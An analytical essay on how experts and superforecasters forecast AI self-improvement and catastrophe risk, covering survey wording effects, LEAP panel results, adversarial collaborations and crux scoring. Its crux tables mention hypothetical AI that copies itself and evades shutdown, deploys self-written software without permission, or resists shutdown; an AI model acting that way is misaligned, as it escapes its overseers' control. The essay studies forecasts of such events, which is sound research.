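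Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Those who answered about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have considered adoption, despite being instructed not to.

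Changing how experts are asked for a date has a smaller effect, but it still moves the answer by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the main forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If two surveys used different wording, a reader could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change of mind or a disagreement between two groups.

Researchers' answers to the survey's questions about an intelligence explosion depended heavily on the time span they were asked about. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance that it would be thirty years after. The survey can therefore be cited as evidence that researchers doubt an explosion or that they expect one, depending on which figure is quoted.

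Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a particular argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct", and the median answer was the band from 41% to 60%. But the argument is conditional on AI doing nearly all research and development. Someone who thinks AI will never get that far could still accept it, so accepting it doesn't show that a person holds the acceleration view. The band is also so wide that a change of almost 20 percentage points could go unnoticed.

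### A share of a panel is not a probability

A similar problem caused a dispute over the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part. One question presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

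The question asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question hadn't asked how probable each scenario was.

Critics pointed out that the probability of an outcome is different from the share of a panel that will choose it. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. On average she expects 30% of the panel to choose it (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%), but the single most likely result is 15%. So she could answer 20%, 30% or 15% with the same beliefs, depending on how she understood the question.

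People with different beliefs could also give the same answer. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, but expects half the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, would also expect an average of 30%. These two forecasters would appear to agree completely in the survey, although one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does.

The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's votes give a definite result against which to score the forecasts. It corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers argued that the mistake had no large effect on their main findings, which is fair, because most of the other questions concern measurable things such as electricity use. But this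 was one of the few questions close to the dispute over acceleration, and at least one panellist said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others did.

The panel's later question about AGI is clearer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. They then estimated when this would happen if it did, and the median expert gave 2050.

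With this wording, experts give a real probability, but readers can still misunderstand the date. The 2050 forecast is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when 62.5% of the conditional forecast has passed. The median expert put half of that forecast before 2050 and three quarters before 2065, which suggests a date of around 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians from different people. Comparing 2050 with an unconditional forecast from another survey would therefore introduce an error of about seven years, which could exaggerate or hide a disagreement.

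### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Experts' forecasts can cover a wide range because the experts disagree, or because each of them is unsure. LEAP's researchers measured both. On many questions, each expert gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, combined the distributions, and divided the variance of the result into two parts:

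total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 30% of working hours and another expects 10%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within their forecasts and the variance between their means are both 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance. If two other experts both expect 20%, each with a standard deviation of 14 points, their combined forecast has the same mean and almost the same variance, but they don't disagree. A summary that gave only the combined mean and spread couldn't distinguish these two pairs.

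Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance across all the questions that allowed this calculation, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for 49%. The median forecast for the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 18%, and disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance in forecasts of the share of new drug sales in 2027 that would come from drugs discovered with AI.

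Overconfidence may make the disagreement look more important than it is. If the experts' ranges should have been 1.5 times as wide, the variance within their forecasts would be 2.25 times as large, and the share due to disagreement would fall from 51% to about 32%. The split also leaves out questions that asked only for a single probability, so it can't show how much experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

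You also can't judge how uncertain experts are from how much they disagree. *The behavior of uncertainty and disagreement and their roles in economic prediction* found that the two hardly moved together in a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* explains that forecasters can share the same uncertainty about future shocks to the economy. They might all make similar forecasts and all be badly wrong.

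Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP, and these were rarely statistically significant. In Field and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, staff at the leading AI companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research. LEAP's results don't show that people inside and outside those companies agree about AI self-improvement, because its industry group included many people from other companies and most of its questions were about the wider effects of AI.

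The experts' written explanations are more informative than the variance. One expert thought that nothing since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 justified expecting rapid AI progress over the next five years. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. They drew opposite conclusions from the same three years, much as described at the CSET workshop. Their probabilities alone would have shown that they disagreed, but not that the disagreement was about what the recent past implied.

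### What happened with climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, but in 2013, after 34 years of better satellites, computers and climate models, it gave the same range as Charney's panel.

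Scientists made some progress even while the numbers stayed the same. Charney's panel didn't say how probable its range was, but by 2013 the IPCC gave the same range at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, half its previous width.

Much of the narrowing came from combining different kinds of evidence. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues assessed three main lines of evidence: how clouds and other processes respond to warming, how much the Earth has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how its temperature changed in the distant past. For each line, they estimated how probable the evidence would be at each value of climate sensitivity, then multiplied the results. A value below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three.

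The lines of evidence are useful together because each is vulnerable to different errors. For example, uncertainty about pollution makes recent warming hard to interpret but doesn't affect estimates of ice-age temperatures. If three independent lines each favour 3°C over 1.5°C by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1.

While the official range stayed the same, Morgan and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed climate scientists one at a time. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan concludes that the IPCC's consensus ranges were often narrower than the ranges individual scientists gave. In the 2010 study, for example, ten of 14 scientists thought there was more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C. The IPCC's "likely" range implied a chance of about 17% at most, if the remaining probability was split evenly above and below the range.

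Individual answers could also be much further apart than a consensus statement suggested. Morgan's main example is a 2007 study of whether a large system of Atlantic currents would collapse. Some of the 12 scientists put the chance of a collapse close to zero if the world warmed by 4°C by 2100, while three put it above 40%. Morgan advised the IPCC to question its authors separately before they began writing a consensus. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, makes the same point about official risk assessments.

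The interviews also revealed agreement that a survey of final estimates would have missed. In 2010 all 14 scientists ranked the effects of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming. They differed over how much warming to expect but agreed on where better evidence would help most. Most of them expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next twenty years, yet the IPCC halved its range of estimates within eleven years.

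The comparison is encouraging, but AI forecasters start from a worse position. Climate scientists agree on what climate sensitivity is and on most of the physics behind it. The closest equivalent for AI self-improvement is *r*, the returns to research effort. Researchers disagree about how to define its inputs, and most estimates rely on the same few years of history. AI forecasters also have no past intelligence explosions to study, whereas climate scientists can study ancient climates.

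### Questions that would show why experts disagree

A questionnaire on AI self-improvement should ask about the steps that could lead to an intelligence explosion, not just the final probability. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will take over all AI research by 2030, and a 30% chance that progress will then accelerate sharply. Another gives 30% for the first step and 80% for the second. Both give the whole sequence a 24% chance, so they seem to agree. But if AI did take over all the research, the first would put the chance of sharp acceleration at 30% and the second at 80%.

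Morgan describes researchers using probability trees for a similar purpose, to study the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Health experts gave probabilities for rival accounts of how the chemical affects the body, not just an overall risk. For AI, the branches could include whether setting research directions is the same kind of work as coding, and whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers.

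Some of these questions are too abstract to ask directly. Few AI researchers have a considered opinion about an elasticity of substitution, for example. *Reference Case Methods* recommends asking about things experts could observe. An analyst could instead ask how much faster a company's software would improve if the company had ten times as many automated researchers but the same computers, and then work out the elasticity that the answer implies.

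The questionnaire should also ask how probable each possible observation is if each view is correct. LEAP has already asked about some relevant observations. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute treats such scores as a sign of how far AI could help to improve itself. But a forecast of a score doesn't show how the expert would interpret it. To find that out, the questionnaire would also need to ask how probable a high score is if a sharp acceleration is coming, and how probable it is if one isn't.

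If Alice answered 60% and 30%, and Bob answered 60% to both, the researchers would know before the result arrived that a high score couldn't bring the two closer together. They could then ask Bob why he thinks a high score is as likely without acceleration as with it.

Conditional questions can also separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about its effects. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, a March 2026 survey asked economists for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Economists whose forecasts still differ under the same scenario must disagree about the economy as well.

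The researchers could test for wording effects by giving different versions of a question to random halves of the panel, as Grace and colleagues did. They should also let people say that a question is outside their expertise. Experts in the flame-retardant study wished they had had that option, because having no basis for an answer isn't the same as having very low confidence in one.

LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on surveys of five or six questions, so collecting a full set of probabilities for each mechanism and observation would take time and might require interviews. Interviews also let researchers ask follow-up questions. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and changes the answer, but more often the expert knows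 about it and doubts that the other group calibrated its instruments properly.

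## Does structured debate bring forecasters together?

In an interview, an expert can explain a view without having to defend it to someone who disagrees. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has run two exercises in which people with opposing views on AI debated for weeks or months and gave probabilities. Both concerned the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe, not AI self-improvement itself. The institute also ran a survey with METR that covered acceleration, but it didn't involve debate.

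### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, it had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, forecast threats to humanity and explained their reasoning. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments.

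Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views through debate. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

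Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups gave similar forecasts where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. An intelligence explosion has never happened either, so this pattern is a reason to doubt that forecasts of one will converge.

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do when nobody will check a forecast for decades. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

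The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI progress to compound would give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because what other participants believe is a matter of fact. By Aumann's reasoning, someone who learns that well-informed people are less worried than she thought should usually become a little less worried too.

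Critics suspected that the participants hadn't argued enough. Scott Alexander doubted that people could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, felt he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. The institute's next study gave a smaller group far more time on one question.

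### Twenty-two people and one question

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks considering the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

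Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute started its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

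| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of this was due to debate. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously, as they had begun to do after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

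Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why participants still disagreed. At the end, they listed the other side's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves had argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side treated the outcome it expected as the default.

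Researchers in other fields report mixed results from adversarial collaborations. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together and could see the results, whereas the participants in the AI debate had to argue about evidence that mostly wouldn't exist until 2030.

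### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast of something larger. The institute looked for good cruxes by asking participants how likely each candidate event was, and how likely they would think catastrophe was if it happened. From these answers it calculated whether learning the outcome should bring two people's forecasts of catastrophe closer together.

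The method also works for Alice and Bob, who put the probability of sharp acceleration at 0.6 and 0.1, a gap of 0.5. It averages the gap they would have if the event happened and the gap they would have if it didn't, weighting each by how likely that outcome is. If the average is below 0.5, the crux should bring them closer together.

| | Crux C | Crux D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability for the crux | 50% | 50% |
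| Bob's probability for the crux | 50% | 15% |
| Forecasts if it happens (Alice, Bob) | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.75, 0.45 |
| Forecasts if it doesn't (Alice, Bob) | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.04 |
| Gap if it happens | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Gap if it doesn't | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Expected gap | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For crux C, the two gaps are equally likely, so the expected gap is the average of 0.65 and 0.35, or 0.50. For crux D, Alice and Bob disagree about the weights, which Rosenberg and colleagues handle by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Alice's odds for D are 1 and Bob's are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The square root of their product is 0.42, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%. The expected gap is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.41, or about 0.38. A simple average of their probabilities gives almost the same answer.

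Crux C would move Alice by 20 percentage points whatever the result, but on average it wouldn't bring her closer to Bob. Under the constraint that Dorst explains, each forecaster's present probability equals the average of their possible future ones, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If Alice and Bob use the same weights, the expected gap between them can't be smaller than the present one. They can expect the result to bring them closer, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely each outcome is.

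This is why it mattered that Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini found no near-term predictions on which their camps strongly disagreed. If both camps think a result equally likely, it could still bring them together, but the opposite result should drive them apart enough to cancel the benefit.

### What the best cruxes were worth

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each, and asked four questions that took about an hour. The table gives the median probabilities for some of the events, all with a 2030 deadline. It also shows how much of the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant the answer should remove, taking the median of all 121 such pairs. A negative figure means that the disagreement should grow.

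| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
| AI writes better AI-writing software unasked and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 1.58% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.43% |
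| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | −1.01% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.33% |

The question about self-copying AI, in its short or long version, was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the middle pair on the long version, the sceptic (called Blake in the study) gave an existential catastrophe a 0.20% chance and the concerned participant (Yael) gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

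Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance and Yael thought 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Weighted this way, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 5.35% in the table.

The best crux therefore worked mainly by making concerned participants less worried if nothing alarming happened. The median sceptic would have become ten times as worried after an alarming finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change her mind much, because she can't give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Sceptics about acceleration usually start from less extreme probabilities, so they can expect larger changes. Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, for example, could rise to 60% or fall to zero without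 inconsistency.

The software-writing and efficiency questions are closest to AI self-improvement. Both groups tended to see a sudden 100-fold efficiency gain as a sign that AI could improve itself, and nearly everyone would have been more worried if it happened. Neither question removed much disagreement, partly because both groups thought the event unlikely. The coding milestone fits the pattern of crux C because the groups gave it similar probabilities and its expected effect was slightly negative.

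Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. For instance, whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. People who argue about near-term growth may therefore be spending time on a question that wouldn't change either side's view of the risk.

### What kept the two groups apart

The groups agreed more about where AI was heading than about how fast it would get there. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI would occur within the next thousand years, and the sceptics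 gave 30%.

Some of their arguments resemble those in the dispute between the acceleration and plateau views. Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that adoption would be slow even after the technology existed. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what goals AI systems would have, whether they could kill everyone and how well society would respond. A person could expect an intelligence explosion and still consider a catastrophe unlikely, so the participants' failure to agree about risk doesn't show that they would also fail to agree about acceleration.

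The groups also started with different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient, and that the groups disagreed about humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate AI.

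Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. One commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. People who forecast acceleration similarly have to rely on theory, since no earlier research tool set off runaway progress.

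Each group would have learned most from people like themselves changing their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If prominent AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his or her own. Agreement of the kind Aumann described requires people to treat each other's opinions as evidence, which these participants largely didn't do.

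Participants also disagreed within camps. The institute asked whether a catastrophe would be more or less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority saying less likely. Some people thought such growth would show that powerful AI was controllable, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. As with Alice, Bob and the coding evidence, the direction of the update depended on background assumptions.

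### A survey about acceleration itself

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029. The survey defined this as a two-year gain in "effective compute" equal to the gain over the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and how efficiently a model's methods use it. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

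| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5 when forecasters supposed that AI could do the month-long projects, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Of the three exercises' results, this one gives the most reason to hope that evidence will bring forecasters together, but it covers only the case where AI succeeds.

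Suppose a superforecaster gives acceleration an 8% chance and thinks AI has a 30% chance of succeeding at the projects by the deadline. If success would raise her forecast to 18%, failure must lower it to about 4%. Now suppose an expert gives acceleration a 20% chance, also gives success a 30% chance, and would rise to 20.5% after success. Failure would leave the expert's forecast close to 20%, so the gap would widen from 12 points to about 16. Failure would lower the expert's forecast more if she had been almost certain of success, so the crux's value depends on how likely each side thinks success is. This arithmetic applies to each person's forecasts, though group medians don't have to follow it exactly.

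The choice of test also mattered. Both groups said they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

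The groups still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect society. The extreme effects included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups thought these would be much more likely after a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, and they raised their forecasts by similar factors. But equal factors can widen the gap in percentage points. Doubling forecasts of 18% and 0.5% increases the gap between them from 17.5 to 35 points.

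The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on this, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. Evidence from inside AI companies might therefore resolve much of the disagreement about acceleration but hardly reduce the disagreement about its consequences.

With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one or two different participants could have changed it substantially. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research. METR says the group doesn't represent AI experts in general and treats the results as only suggestive.

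### Do people know how they would react?

Both the crux scores and the pilot rely on people to predict how they would respond to evidence they haven't seen. The 2023 study provides a rough check, because it asked about self-copying AI twice, with slightly different wording. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise the chance of catastrophe to 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the hour-long version. The median concerned participant put the probability of the finding itself at 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one. If these answers can change so much with more thought, they may change again when the event happens.

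Participants also never said what they would believe if an event didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that from the other answers, and small errors in those answers can have a large effect. If Yael had said 26.5% instead of 30.5% for the chance of catastrophe after an alarming finding, the calculated chance without such a finding would have been 21.2% instead of 19.4%, and about half of the expected convergence with Blake would have disappeared.

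People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists shutdown. Someone who already fears AI might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that only technically counts. If the real event was more serious than the sceptic had imagined, she could reasonably change her mind more than she had predicted.

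Seeing a result may also affect people more than imagining it does. Joe Carlsmith writes that many people become much more worried about AI when a new model such as GPT-4 comes out. This can make sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so quickly, but a good Bayesian who expected the improvement would already have taken it into account. If forecasters often react like this, their conditional answers will understate how much they later change their minds. People who explain away unwelcome results will change their minds less than they predicted.

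The study also asked about one crux at a time. Several surprising events together might change people's forecasts much more than any one of them, but the effects can't simply be added up, because the events are related. For example, an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown is probably also good at writing software.

Most of the 2023 questions will have answers by 2030. On the tournament questions that have already closed, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts in 2030 and compare how much they changed their minds with how much they had said they would.

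## Have forecasts moved closer as evidence has arrived?

Since 2022, most forecasters who have revised their views on AI have come to expect faster progress. Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together on some questions. But there is little evidence that individuals agree more than they used to, and in late 2026 some who already expected the fastest progress moved their dates earlier again.

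Forecasters can move in the same direction without getting closer, as Alice and Bob did when one finding raised both their probabilities and widened the gap between them. Two groups can also reach the same average forecast while their members still disagree widely. If half of one group expects a milestone in 2030 and half expects it in 2070, the group's average is 2050, the same as that of a group where everyone expects 2050.

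### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that participants gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
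| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, specialists gave the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But largely the same improvements in language models probably produced all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result would.

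The specialists were not better forecasters in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

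Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both did worse than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little change score well on such questions, so the scores are a poor way to identify those who would foresee a sudden acceleration.

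The institute also found that the most accurate participants didn't share a view of the long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had mostly been worried, or mostly unworried, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards them. So far the results give neither side that reason, although many more questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

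More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. Todd compared several groups' predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts came closer but also underestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September.

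Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The errors are therefore a good reason to expect faster gains in capability, but a weaker reason to expect those gains to transform the economy quickly. Someone who holds Narayanan and Kapoor's view could accept all these results.

### The same question, nine months apart

The best test of convergence is to ask the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to give a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Unlike LEAP's disputed question about scenarios,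 this one asked for the panellists' own probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level that people expected, using only those who had answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups raised their forecasts. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. By spring 2026 both gave nearly identical probabilities to the higher levels. But the public raised its forecasts only slightly, so its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and its distance from the superforecasters doubled.

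These averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 40 (15%) raised their forecast by more than one level and about 29 (11%) lowered it by more than one, over the same nine months of news. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level is a large gap, equal to the difference between electricity and agriculture.

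Some of the movement may be noise, since people who have learned nothing new still won't give exactly the same answer when asked again nine months later. The percentages also don't show whether the panel's spread narrowed. It would have narrowed if the people who raised their forecasts had started low and those who lowered them had started high, and widened if the reverse was true.

One result suggests that forecasts may have moved closer. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. The most common choice among superforecasters also rose, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". More experts now agree on the most likely level, but the other 47% could still have moved further apart.

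The panel's forecasts for AGI are harder to compare over time. In spring 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The 26-year range between the quartiles reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030.

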